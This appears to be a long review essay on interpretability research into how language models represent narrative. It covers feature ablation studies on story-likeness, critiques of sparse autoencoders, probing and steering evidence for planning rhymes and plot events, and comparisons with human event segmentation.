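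Piper and Bagga (2025), in *NarraDetect*, reduced this to three ratings from 1 to 5. Agency is how far a passage centres on a few consistent characters who experience events. Event sequencing is how clearly events follow one another. World building is how easily a reader can picture and inhabit the scene. Narrativity is the mean:

narrativity = (agency + event sequencing + world building) / 3

The ratings don't account for the occasion of telling or require any disruption. A thriller passage in which a man hides beside a church and watches a woman buy food scored 5.0, while a philosophical passage about laws of nature scored 1.2.

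Piper and Bagga's collection has over 13,000 five-sentence passages from 18 genres, including fairy tales, memoirs, contracts and scientific abstracts. Three literature students rated 394 of them. Liu and colleagues had language models rate the rest, used those passages to choose components, and kept the student-rated passages for testing.

### Choosing components and switching them off

The study covers GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three kinds of component. Two are attention heads and neurons, the individual units inside a multilayer perceptron. The third is the sparse autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time:

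x ≈ b + Σ zⱼ dⱼ

Here x is the hidden state, b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is how active that feature is. Each of Llama's hidden states has 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder for each layer has about 32,000 features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

For each passage, Liu and colleagues averaged a component's activity over all the tokens. They selected the component if this average, c, had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity, n:

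ρ(c, n) ≥ 0.5

A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Liu and colleagues then ablated all the selected components of one kind together. For heads and neurons they set the output to zero, and for features they subtracted zⱼdⱼ from the hidden state. The test is a second correlation:

ρ(ΔL, n)

ΔL is how much the ablation raises prediction loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A positive correlation means that ΔL tends to be larger on more narrative passages. The comparison ablations disabled ten random sets, each with the same number of components.

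| Model | Components | Number ablated | Correlation, selected | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small | Heads | 2 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2-Small | Neurons | 2,534 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2-Small | Features | 695 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Heads | 3 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Neurons | 3,470 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Features | 2,529 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Heads | 28 | 0.27 | −0.06 |
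| Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons | 4,157 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Features | 1,211 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The correlations for features are high, but they could mostly come from a simple difference between stories and other texts. The students' ratings cluster below 2 and above 4. If the ablation always did more harm to passages from the 11 narrative genres than to those from the 7 others, and the harm varied at random within each group, the correlation would be about 0.7. The harm therefore seems to depend mainly on whether a passage is a story, though it also tracks degrees of narrativity to some extent.

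### What the models wrote without them

Liu and colleagues then asked Gemma and Llama for stories and explanations on 90 topics, and two other language models rated the results. They left out GPT-2 because it could not write coherently enough. Ablating the selected features lowered average narrativity by 1.5 points in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, compared with 0.4 and 0.1 for random features. Llama sometimes stopped writing stories and gave replies such as "I don't know what to write about a disappearance." But the drop in narrativity was about as large when they excluded prompts with very short or repetitive outputs.

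Three members of the team also compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories. Llama wrote one story in each pair with the narrative features turned off and the other with a random set of features turned off, and the raters didn't know which was which. By majority vote, the story written with random features off was the more narrative in 78 pairs, or 87 percent. This confirms that the ratings by language models were sensible. It is weaker evidence about why the stories changed, since a reader would also find a text less story-like if turning off the narrative features had damaged Llama's writing in general.

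Liu and colleagues assigned each feature to the dimension its activity correlated with best, which gave three groups. They then asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle, with all features intact and with each group ablated. The intact model wrote about a cyclist who swerves away from a car, hits a pothole and falls off. Without the agency features, it wrote advice beginning "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience". Without the event features, it wrote about a boy called John who has a flat tyre, can't ride his bicycle and wants to go to the park, but doesn't get anywhere. Removing the world-building features barely changed the ratings, and in that story the narrator gets a flat tyre and later rides home happily.

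The bicycle example is unusually clear. In a randomly sampled example about competition for water, removing the event features lowered the event sequencing rating only from 4.5 to 4. The table gives the average change in each rating over all the story prompts.

| Model and features removed | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, agency | −2.48 | −1.96 | −1.60 |
| Gemma, event | −1.19 | −1.55 | −0.92 |
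| Gemma, world | −1.10 | −1.17 | −0.77 |
| Llama, agency | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Llama, event | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| Llama, world | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Removing the agency features harmed event sequencing more than removing the event features did. Group size could explain this in Gemma, where the agency group is almost twice as large, but not in Llama, where the two groups are nearly the same size. Removing the world-building features had no selective effect and lowered event sequencing more than it lowered world building.

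Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models' implicit theory of narrative centres on agents. A simpler explanation is that advice on bicycle repair has nobody in it to do one thing after another or inhabit a scene, so all three ratings fall together. Removing the agency features had much the same effect on Llama as asking it for a different kind of text. Llama's stories had an average agency rating of 4.05, which fell to about 1.7 when the features were removed. The intact model's rating is 1.78 when it is asked for an explanation.

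### Story endings, blog posts and science questions

If the features help a model follow a story, removing them should also make it worse at answering questions about stories. Liu and colleagues tested this with the Story Cloze Test and CosmosQA, which asks about unstated causes and effects in personal blog posts. Their control was OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They also used three tests of confabulation, in which the model should prefer true or supported statements to false or unsupported ones. Some researchers regard confabulation as a kind of storytelling, so removing narrative features might improve these scores.

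The table gives accuracy in percent before ablation, and the change in percentage points after removing the selected or random features.

| Test | Gemma, intact | Selected | Random | Llama, intact | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze, English | 82.7 | −11.6 | −2.6 | 85.0 | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| CosmosQA | 42.6 | −6.2 | −3.4 | 81.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 69.4 | −0.5 | −3.1 | 86.9 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
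| TruthfulQA | 25.0 | +3.4 | +0.6 | 28.9 | +2.9 | +0.5 |
| FaithDial | 67.6 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 68.0 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| BEGIN | 85.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 85.8 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

The Story Cloze result is the clearest, although a model can get many of that test's answers from wording alone. Liu and colleagues chose the features using English passages, but disabling those features also lowered scores on the Russian, Chinese and Hindi versions in Gemma, though not in Llama. CosmosQA scores fell a little, and OpenBookQA scores fell no more than they did under random ablation, as Liu and colleagues expected. The confabulation results were mixed, with scores rising on TruthfulQA, falling on FaithDial in Gemma, and hardly changing on BEGIN.

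Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it would be circular to use tests built from stories to infer that narrative is a general resource for making sense of things.

### How much the ablation removes

The main weakness of the study is its comparison with random features. The selection rule picks features that are more active on stories, and ablating a feature subtracts its activity, so the ablation removes more from a story's hidden states than from a contract's. Removing more will usually do more harm, whatever the features represent, so a positive correlation between harm and narrativity is partly built into the method.

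Random sets of the same size don't control for this. Many sparse autoencoder features are rarely active, so removing 1,211 random ones from the roughly one million in Llama may change very little. The benchmarks have the same problem, because the selected features are presumably less active on science questions than on blog posts, which leaves less to remove.

Liu and colleagues note that they did not match the random sets for layer or size of contribution. Both can be matched. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control that adds random features until their combined contribution is about as large as that of the selected set. In the narrative study, the contributions would have to match for each passage separately, so that the control also removed more from stories. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compares five heads chosen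 for a copying task in GPT-2 with 1,000 random draws, including draws from the same layers. Ablating the chosen heads had a much larger effect, but the evidence that this effect was specific to the task was weak. An ablation can therefore pass a stricter comparison than the one in the narrative study and still provide little evidence of a component's function.

Setting components to zero is also a problem, mainly for the neurons, because zero is not necessarily a neutral value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. A common alternative is to substitute the component's average activity. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tried both methods on grammatical tasks. The two methods' effects correlated almost perfectly in Llama but only at 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. The high figure for GPT-2's neurons may therefore depend on which method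 is used.

### Genre, grammar and full stops

Judging by the averages that Liu and colleagues report, differences between genres account for about three-quarters of the variation in the narrativity ratings. A component that recognised genres could therefore score well. The selected features correlate with narrativity much less strongly within single genres. The median correlation is 0.17 to 0.21 for fables, 0.42 to 0.45 for histories, and just under 0.3 across all genres.

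Some of the drop in correlation within genres is expected, because passages in the same genre vary less in how narrative they are, and a narrower range lowers any correlation. Nearly all fables, for example, are highly narrative. On a rough calculation, a feature with a correlation of 0.5 across all the passages would fall to about 0.28 within genres for this reason alone. The selected features probably do respond to something that varies within a genre, since random features had within-genre correlations of zero, but it need not be narrative structure. Piper and Bagga trained a classifier only on parts of speech, while suppressing information about genre, and it still separated narrative from non-narrative passages with an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

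The published descriptions of the features are a further reason for doubt. A language model wrote them before the study, from examples of text on which each feature was active. Some fit the theory well, such as one Gemma feature's description, "sentences containing significant chronological or sequential events". But many describe grammar or punctuation. One Gemma feature, described as "punctuation and sentence endings", has a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. Three other Gemma features with nearly identical descriptions ended up in different groups, one each under agency, event sequencing and world building.

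A feature that only detects full stops could pass the selection rule. Every passage has five sentences, and the rule averages activity over all the tokens. A 50-word story has a full stop every ten words, while a 200-word extract from a contract has one every forty, so the feature's average activity would be about four times higher on the story. If stories in the collection tend to have shorter sentences, full-stop detectors will correlate with narrativity, and ablating them will disturb a larger share of each story than of other passages.

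A more favourable interpretation is that a feature active at full stops might carry information about the events just described. A full stop is the first point at which a left-to-right model has seen the whole sentence, so it is a convenient place to store a summary. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found evidence of this in short texts about what characters like. When irrelevant words separated a phrase such as "John loves parties." from the question, the state at the full stop could matter up to 15 percent more to the answer than the states at the phrase itself.

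Models vary in how much they rely on such summaries. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) zeroed hidden states in models they had trained further on logic puzzles. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the states at full stops and question marks were both sufficient and necessary for good answers. No layer of their Gemma model met both conditions. The favourable interpretation is therefore weakest for the model family with the most striking punctuation feature.

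Short descriptions of features can't settle what kind of text the features respond to. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists many separate features with almost the same description, and one of them marks sentence boundaries mainly in academic and historical prose. A feature described as "punctuation" may therefore respond mainly to one kind of text.

### Are the features real?

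Researchers have become more sceptical of sparse autoencoders in general. One complaint is that features often mix several concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes this to training, which rewards accurate reconstruction from few features but doesn't directly reward keeping concepts apart. Another complaint is that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so a given set of features is one of several ways to divide the same hidden states.

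Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the most direct test. They first built artificial data from 3,200 known features with realistic frequencies. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these features, although they reproduced 71 percent of the variation in the data. The researchers then trained autoencoders on real hidden states, including those of Gemma-2-2B, and forced some to keep their directions close to random starting values. The restricted autoencoders were nearly as interpretable as ordinary ones (0.87 against 0.90) and just as good for making targeted changes to a model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). Their features even had plausible descriptions, such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

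That description would fit well among the event-sequencing features. Liu and colleagues found that a classifier could predict a feature's group from its description with a score of 0.53 to 0.58, where chance is 0.33, and they take this as some support for the three dimensions. Given Korznikov and colleagues' results, this evidence would be more convincing if the same procedure failed on features with nearly random directions.

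The criticism weakens the ablation results much less. When Liu and colleagues subtract a set of directions and the model stops writing stories, the effect is real whether or not each direction represents a single concept. The effect supports a claim about the whole set, but not about a single "agency feature" or "event feature".

### A story, or this story

A model can represent that a text is a story without representing what happens in it. The narrativity score should stay the same if Ana and Ben swap roles in the letter story, or if the letter ends up in a drawer instead of a coat. It should also stay the same if Ben moves the letter after Ana opens the desk, because the instructions for rating event sequencing allow events to appear out of order, and the rating depends only on how clearly there is a sequence. Components chosen for their correlation with this score therefore don't have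 to distinguish any of these versions.

Some of the selected components might still track characters and objects. Stories usually contain more of both, so components that track them could be more active on stories and pass the selection rule. But attention heads, which retrieved the relevant facts in the belief experiments, had the weakest effects here. A head that retrieves what Bob believes may produce output of about the same size on any kind of text, in which case the rule would not select it.

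The study therefore suggests that these models represent how story-like a text is, and that this helps determine what they write next. It offers little evidence that the same components represent the structure of a particular story. With all 1,211 features removed, Llama still answered 79 percent of the CosmosQA questions correctly, so most of what it needs to understand a blog post must be available elsewhere. The example of John's flat tyre is the best hint that the features represent story structure, since the character and his problem remain while the action stalls. But this could also be a change of style, from verbs of action to verbs of state.

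The narrative features could be tested further by altering the text, as Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did for languages in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They selected neurons and features that respond to a particular language. Writing Hindi in the Latin alphabet activated an almost entirely different set, although the words were the same, so the components selected for Hindi depended heavily on its script. Shuffling the words within sentences usually made much less difference. Nobody has yet reported the equivalent test for the narrative features, which would shuffle the sentences of a story and check whether the features remain just as active when the events no longer make sense.

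## Whether models carry information about events they have not yet written

The features that Liu and colleagues removed respond to how story-like a text is, so they reveal little about where a particular story is going. A human author who writes that Ana opened the desk usually already knows that the letter is gone. A language model writes one token at a time, and the letter's location might not be determined until the model reaches the word "coat". Alternatively, the model's hidden states might contain information about the next event well before that.

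Researchers often describe such information as planning, but the word covers three different claims:

1. A probe can predict later parts of a text from the model's hidden states.
2. The hidden states allow better predictions than the text so far does.
3. The model uses the information to prepare for what comes later.

Evidence for the first claim is fairly easy to find. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for one more sentence that introduces an animal. Before a model wrote anything, a probe on its hidden states could predict, well above chance, which of four animals it would choose. Dong and colleagues count any such success as planning, although they leave open whether the hidden states influence what the model writes.

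The result is less surprising than it sounds because the models always picked their most probable token, so the prompt alone determined the whole response. A first sentence about a pond also makes a frog more likely than a camel. The study compared its probes only with guessing, not with a classifier that reads the prompt.

The second claim needs some care, because a model computes its hidden states from the text. In Harding's terms,

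I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; text)

where Z is some property of the rest of the story, h is the hidden state, and the text includes the prompt. The state can't contain more information about Z than the text does. A comparison can only show that the state makes the information easier for a simple classifier to read.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even if later text can be predicted well from a model's hidden states, the model may not have prepared for it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for this predictability. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one token because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this also happens to be useful later.

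Suppose Ana and Ben are quarreling, and choosing the next word requires this information. Quarrels often end friendships, so a probe might use the information as a breadcrumb to predict the end of the friendship, even if the model's state records only the quarrel.

Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because it adjusts more than one token's computation at a time. When the model predicts token 50 badly, training changes the computation at token 50 and also at the earlier tokens that attention drew on. Wu and colleagues blocked the second kind of change, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but nothing in its training encourages it to make those states useful for later. They measure pre-caching by the myopia gap:

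gap = loss of the myopic model − loss of the ordinary model

The first experiment used an artificial task in which the model receives random numbers one at a time and, at some steps, has to output a sum that depends on a complicated function of each of the previous ten. This is much easier if the model computes the function for each number as it arrives, before the result is useful. In one version of the task, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03, while a program that always answered zero had 1.26. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task demands it.

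Ordinary English seems to require much less pre-caching. With the small GPT-2 architecture, the loss was 3.28 for ordinary training, 3.40 for myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could see only the current token. The myopic model got about 94 percent of the benefit of context without training that rewarded preparing for later tokens. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

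These texts were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment can't show whether a model prepares across a whole story. Pre-caching also needn't involve a forecast, because the stored information can be about the past. At the word "coat", for example, a model might record that the letter has moved, which helps little in predicting the next word but will help with later words if Ana keeps searching.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how closely a model's computation on a prompt relates to its later hidden states. The relation faded quickly when models generated strings from a formal grammar, but lasted when they had to find a path. Preparing ahead presumably helps more with a detective story than with a series of loosely connected adventures.

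### Preparing the way for a word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning more strictly in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept, and this representation must cause the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning). The representation must also cause the model to write words that lead up to the future word or concept (backward planning).

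For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation might stop the model from naming Austin later. That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also helped to produce the "is" in between, which is unlikely because "is" fits any capital.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" only if it is going to write "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen looked for features representing the coming noun in five Qwen-3 models. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a multilayer perceptron's output from its input. Removing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly preferred "a", amplifying those features fivefold made "an" more likely, while amplifying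 random features did not help.

The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was needed. The interventions had almost no effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the usual choice and needs no preparation.

Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the animal experiment. Their probes also predicted the animal, with varying success across models. But when they replaced the hidden states at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal in under 10 percent of cases. They made the replacement at every layer, so it overwrote anything the probe could have found there.

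The model could still attend to the first sentence of the story, so it may have selected an animal from that sentence only when it reached the point of naming one. The words before the animal also gave little evidence of preparation. For example, one continuation has "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would fit many other animals.

### The next event in a story

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked how far ahead hidden states predict events, rather than words. Four open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then marked 23,355 main events, nearly 12 per story.

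It gave each event one or more of three labels. An internal event changes a character's thoughts, feelings or motives. A social event changes a relationship or a social structure. A world-state event changes the world outside the characters, including who has what. Ben removing the letter is a world-state event. If Ana discovered that it was gone, that would be an internal event, and if she then stopped trusting him, that would be a social event. Across the stories, 54.5 percent of events were internal, 25.8 percent social and 58.1 percent world-state.

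Three people checked the annotations in 30 stories written by one model, OLMo. A majority accepted 91.9 percent of the marked events as main events. A majority also accepted 28.6 percent of a set of minor actions that GPT-6 Sol had not marked, so the distinction between main and minor events is somewhat unclear. GPT-6 Sol's labels matched the majority's about as well as the people's labels matched one another's, or better.

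Jung and colleagues saved the hidden state at the end of each event and trained linear probes to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. They trained on 300 stories per model, used 100 to choose settings and tested on the remaining 100. They scored the probes by average precision:

AP = (1/m) Σ (k / rₖ)

Here m is the number of events that have the label, and rₖ is the position of the kth such event when the probe ranks the events from most to least likely. If two of four events are social and the probe ranks them first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. A probe that gives every event the same score would get a score equal to the share of events with the label, 0.5 in this example. The study also weights the events so that each story counts equally.

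The main comparison was with two text-only predictors. Both use Google's gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a passage into a single vector. One predictor receives a vector for the whole story so far, and the other receives an average of vectors for the story's successive parts. The table shows scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels.

| Model that wrote the stories | Same score for every event | Length of story so far | Better main text predictor | Last three sentences | Hidden states |
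|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.541 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.520 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.473 | 0.590 | 0.673 | 0.653 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.575 | 0.590 | 0.656 |

The hidden states outperform both main text predictors in every model, by 0.041 to 0.090. The advantage is slightly smaller, 0.034 to 0.081, against the best text predictor in each row, which is sometimes the one given only the last three sentences.

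A predictor given only the length of the story so far (the length column) achieves between a quarter and two-fifths of the hidden states' gain over a constant score. All the stories came from one prompt, and stories by one model tend to follow similar arcs, so certain kinds of event probably cluster at certain points.

The next table gives the range of gains across the four models for events further ahead.

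| Events ahead | Gain over a constant score | Difference from the better main text predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 to 0.282 | 0.041 to 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.112 to 0.215 | 0.008 to 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.091 to 0.181 | −0.014 to 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.075 to 0.160 | −0.022 to 0.026 |

The gain over a constant score is statistically significant at least four events ahead in every model, and up to nine ahead in Gemma. But the advantage over both text predictors is significant only for the next event. Four events ahead, the text predictor did slightly better than the hidden states in three of the four models. So the first claim holds for several events ahead, but the second, in its weak sense, holds only for the next event.

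Each event began an average of 344 characters, or several dozen words, after the previous one ended, so the probes are probably detecting more than the next few tokens.

It is less clear that they detect a plan. None of the text predictors used the labels of earlier events, and one social event may often follow another, as in a long quarrel. A hidden state might only make it easy to tell that the current scene is a quarrel. Jung and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with breadcrumbs. The author model's states also come from a much larger computation than a general-purpose text vector does, so a different language model reading the same story might predict the next event just as well.

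### Pushing a story toward social events

To find out whether the probe's direction could influence a story, Jung and colleagues steered OLMo with it. They took the direction v that predicted a social event next and added it to the hidden state at one layer:

h′ = h + kσv

Here σ is how much the states at the end of the first event normally vary along v, measured as a standard deviation, and k is the strength. The researchers made the addition at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model wrote. They generated 100 stories for each condition, and GPT-6 Sol labelled the events without being shown which condition a story came from. The table gives the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points.

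| Strength | Toward social events | Away from social events | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −3.1 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

At strength 16, pushing toward social events raised the average number per story from 3.6 to 4.6, and pushing away from them lowered it to 1.4. Story quality mostly held up, though 4 of the 100 stories pushed away from social events had no events at all. At strength 32, pushing toward social events produced disruptive repetition in 8 stories, incoherent text in 5 and no events in 7, and some stories had more than one of these problems.

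The same method failed in Gemma, although Gemma's states predicted whether the next event would be social about as well as OLMo's did. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, no steering strength both raised and lowered the share of social events as intended. At strength 8, steering in either direction lowered the share, and most of the stories were incoherent. At 16 and above, every steered story was incoherent and had no events. Jung and colleagues chose OLMo for the main experiment partly because steering had worked on it in the pilot, and the main experiment's 100 stories reuse the pilot's 30 random seeds, so it is not an independent replication.

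The OLMo result shows that the direction can change what kind of story the model writes, but not that the model normally uses it to prepare the next event. Because the push continues at every token, it also acts while the model is writing each event. It could therefore change the story by making every sentence a little more about relationships, without the model planning any events in advance.

A strength of 16 also moves the state 16 standard deviations along the direction, much further than an ordinary story would. Pushing toward social events at this strength lowered the share of internal events by 7 points and of world-state events by 10, even though one event can have all three labels. To show that the state at the end of one event helps determine the next, researchers would have to change the state only at that point and then let the model continue without further intervention.

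### Planned rhymes

Rhyming poetry allows this kind of intervention. In a 2025 study published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at the company gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end the line with "habit" much more often and changed the words leading up to it. The comparison "like a" disappeared, and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for a word the model had apparently selected itself.

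The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. This result is weaker evidence for planning, because it shows only that the model can write toward a word someone else supplies. They found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

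Three later studies tested open models. In one, Hanna and Ameisen identified features for the rhyme sound at the end of a couplet's first line, suppressed them, and amplified the rhyme features from a different couplet. The largest Qwen-3 model they steered then used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 60 percent of the time it rhymed without steering. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but those changes did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

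In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where the information is located in 14 models. Linear probes could predict the rhyme word from the state at the line break, and in the largest model of each family they predicted it clearly better from that state than from the state one token later. Ma and Rui then replaced states with those from a matched couplet, for example one whose first line ends in "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often, in percent, the second line followed the other couplet's rhyme when they replaced the states at all layers.

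| Model | States replaced at the last word | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the state at the last word, but around layer 30 the influence moved to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. In the other 13 models, the information was often readable at the line break, but replacing it there had almost no effect on the rhyme. The experiment used only five pairs of couplets, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

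Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered 23 models and came to a much broader conclusion, that implicit planning is universal in models from one billion parameters upward. They computed the average difference between states for two rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added it at a single token. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, and had the model complete what remained. It chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, so the words leading up to the rhyme made that family more likely even when nothing indicated that the text was a poem. The same was true of lines the model had written while they steered it toward a new rhyme.

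### Why the rhyme studies disagree

The studies agree more about location than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but at the line break the effect was strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, but they also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma3 27B. They confirmed their results by steering as well, so using steering rather than replacing states explains little of the difference between the studies' conclusions. Gemma3 27B does seem to differ from the other models Ma and Rui tested.

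Much of the disagreement is about what to count as planning. Changing the state at "fright" to resemble the state at "fear" is close to changing the input text, so a model that began selecting a rhyme only at the end of the second line, by attending back to the first, would respond in the same way. Hanna and Ameisen found roughly this process in Qwen-3. Near the end of the second line, certain features lead the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. This resembles how CodeLlama gathered the contents of a box only after the relevant box was identified.

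An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning, because the line break has no sound. But the lack of an effect there doesn't rule out planning. A model could retrieve the rhyme early in the second line and use it to choose the words that follow. Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, so they didn't test this possibility.

Differences in method probably explain more of the disagreement over backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before testing whether the remaining words favoured the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while it completed the line. That steering could let the model find a rhyme after almost any words, which would hide a modest amount of preparation.

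The result of the first test could also come from a shared topic rather than preparation. Lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" tend to be about similar things, so a second line might suit "light" because of its subject. Steering with average differences could change the topic as well as the sound. Comparing rhyme families with the same mix of topics would help to separate the effects of topic and sound. In the "a" and "an" experiments, both teams found that the coming noun influences the article, which is harder to explain by topic. These experiments support planning over a very short distance, since the noun usually comes right after the article.

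### From a rhyme to a plot

In the rhyme studies, a probe could often read the rhyme at a place where 13 of 14 models carried little or no usable rhyme information. Similarly, a model may make no use of the event types that Jung and colleagues could read from its states. Their failure to steer Gemma is consistent with this, though it could also mean that they steered in the wrong way.

Positive findings about rhyme are harder to apply to story events. A rhyme comes at a known position, the first line determines its sound, and few words fit well. A poor choice spoils the couplet at once. An event can happen at many points in a story and take many forms, and a model can usually fix a plot problem by inventing something later. If Ana needs a key that nobody has mentioned, the next paragraph can supply one, so planning ahead matters less in a story than in a couplet.

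The distances also differ. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequencies. Event types remain predictable over much longer stretches, perhaps because they are broad. A quarrel and a reconciliation are both social events, so we could predict the label without knowing whether Ana forgives Ben or never speaks to him again.

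In a plot, backward planning would mean including details because a later event needs them. For example, a model might mention in the first scene that Ben has left his coat in the hall, because in the last scene Ana will find the letter in it. Nobody has yet shown that a representation of the later discovery causes a model to mention the coat. Jung and colleagues' labels can't show this, because they classify events without recording what each one makes possible.

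Weak planning in these experiments is also limited evidence about how well the strongest current models plan. The open models had at most 72 billion parameters, and planning tended to increase with size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because it always supplies the correct earlier words, even where the model would have chosen badly. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may encourage planning more, since the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

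Some models can also write an outline first and look up the next event there instead of holding it in a hidden state. Jung and colleagues turned off the modes in which Qwen and Gemma reason in text before answering.

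## Comparison with human readers and brain recordings

Jung and colleagues used a language model to identify the main events in a story, and people mostly accepted its choices. Psychologists have long studied how people divide stories into events themselves. In a typical experiment, people listen to a story and press a button whenever one meaningful unit ends and another begins. Listeners agree well enough that researchers can use the boundaries they agree on as a standard for models. Researchers can also test whether a model's hidden states predict brain recordings from people who hear or read the same story.

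### Where one event ends

Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 transcripts of three spoken stories. They asked it to copy each story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They compared its line breaks with the event boundaries that listeners in earlier experiments had marked by pressing a button. For the shortest story, "Pieman", 205 people had done this on each of two listenings. The moments when many of them pressed together gave 19 consensus boundaries for the first listening and 20 for the second.

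The researchers matched every boundary to the nearest gap between sentences and measured disagreement by the Hamming distance:

d = (gaps marked in only one of the two versions) / (all gaps)

GPT-3's distance from the consensus was 0.255 for the first listening and 0.245 for the second, both smaller than expected by chance. Over repeated runs, GPT-3 was also closer to the consensus from the first listening than the average listener was (0.261 versus 0.281). For the second listening, when people already knew the story, the difference between GPT-3 and the average listener was no larger than expected by chance.

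The comparison with individual listeners is less impressive than it sounds. The published distances imply that "Pieman" has 94 gaps between sentences. A program that marked no boundaries would be wrong only at the 19 gaps in the first consensus. Its distance would be 0.20, lower than that of GPT-3 or the average listener. When boundaries are rare, marking few of them tends to give a lower Hamming distance, and some listeners marked as many as 86. When the researchers asked GPT-3 for "long" events, it marked fewer boundaries and its distance from the second consensus fell to 0.191, only slightly better than the 0.213 for marking none.

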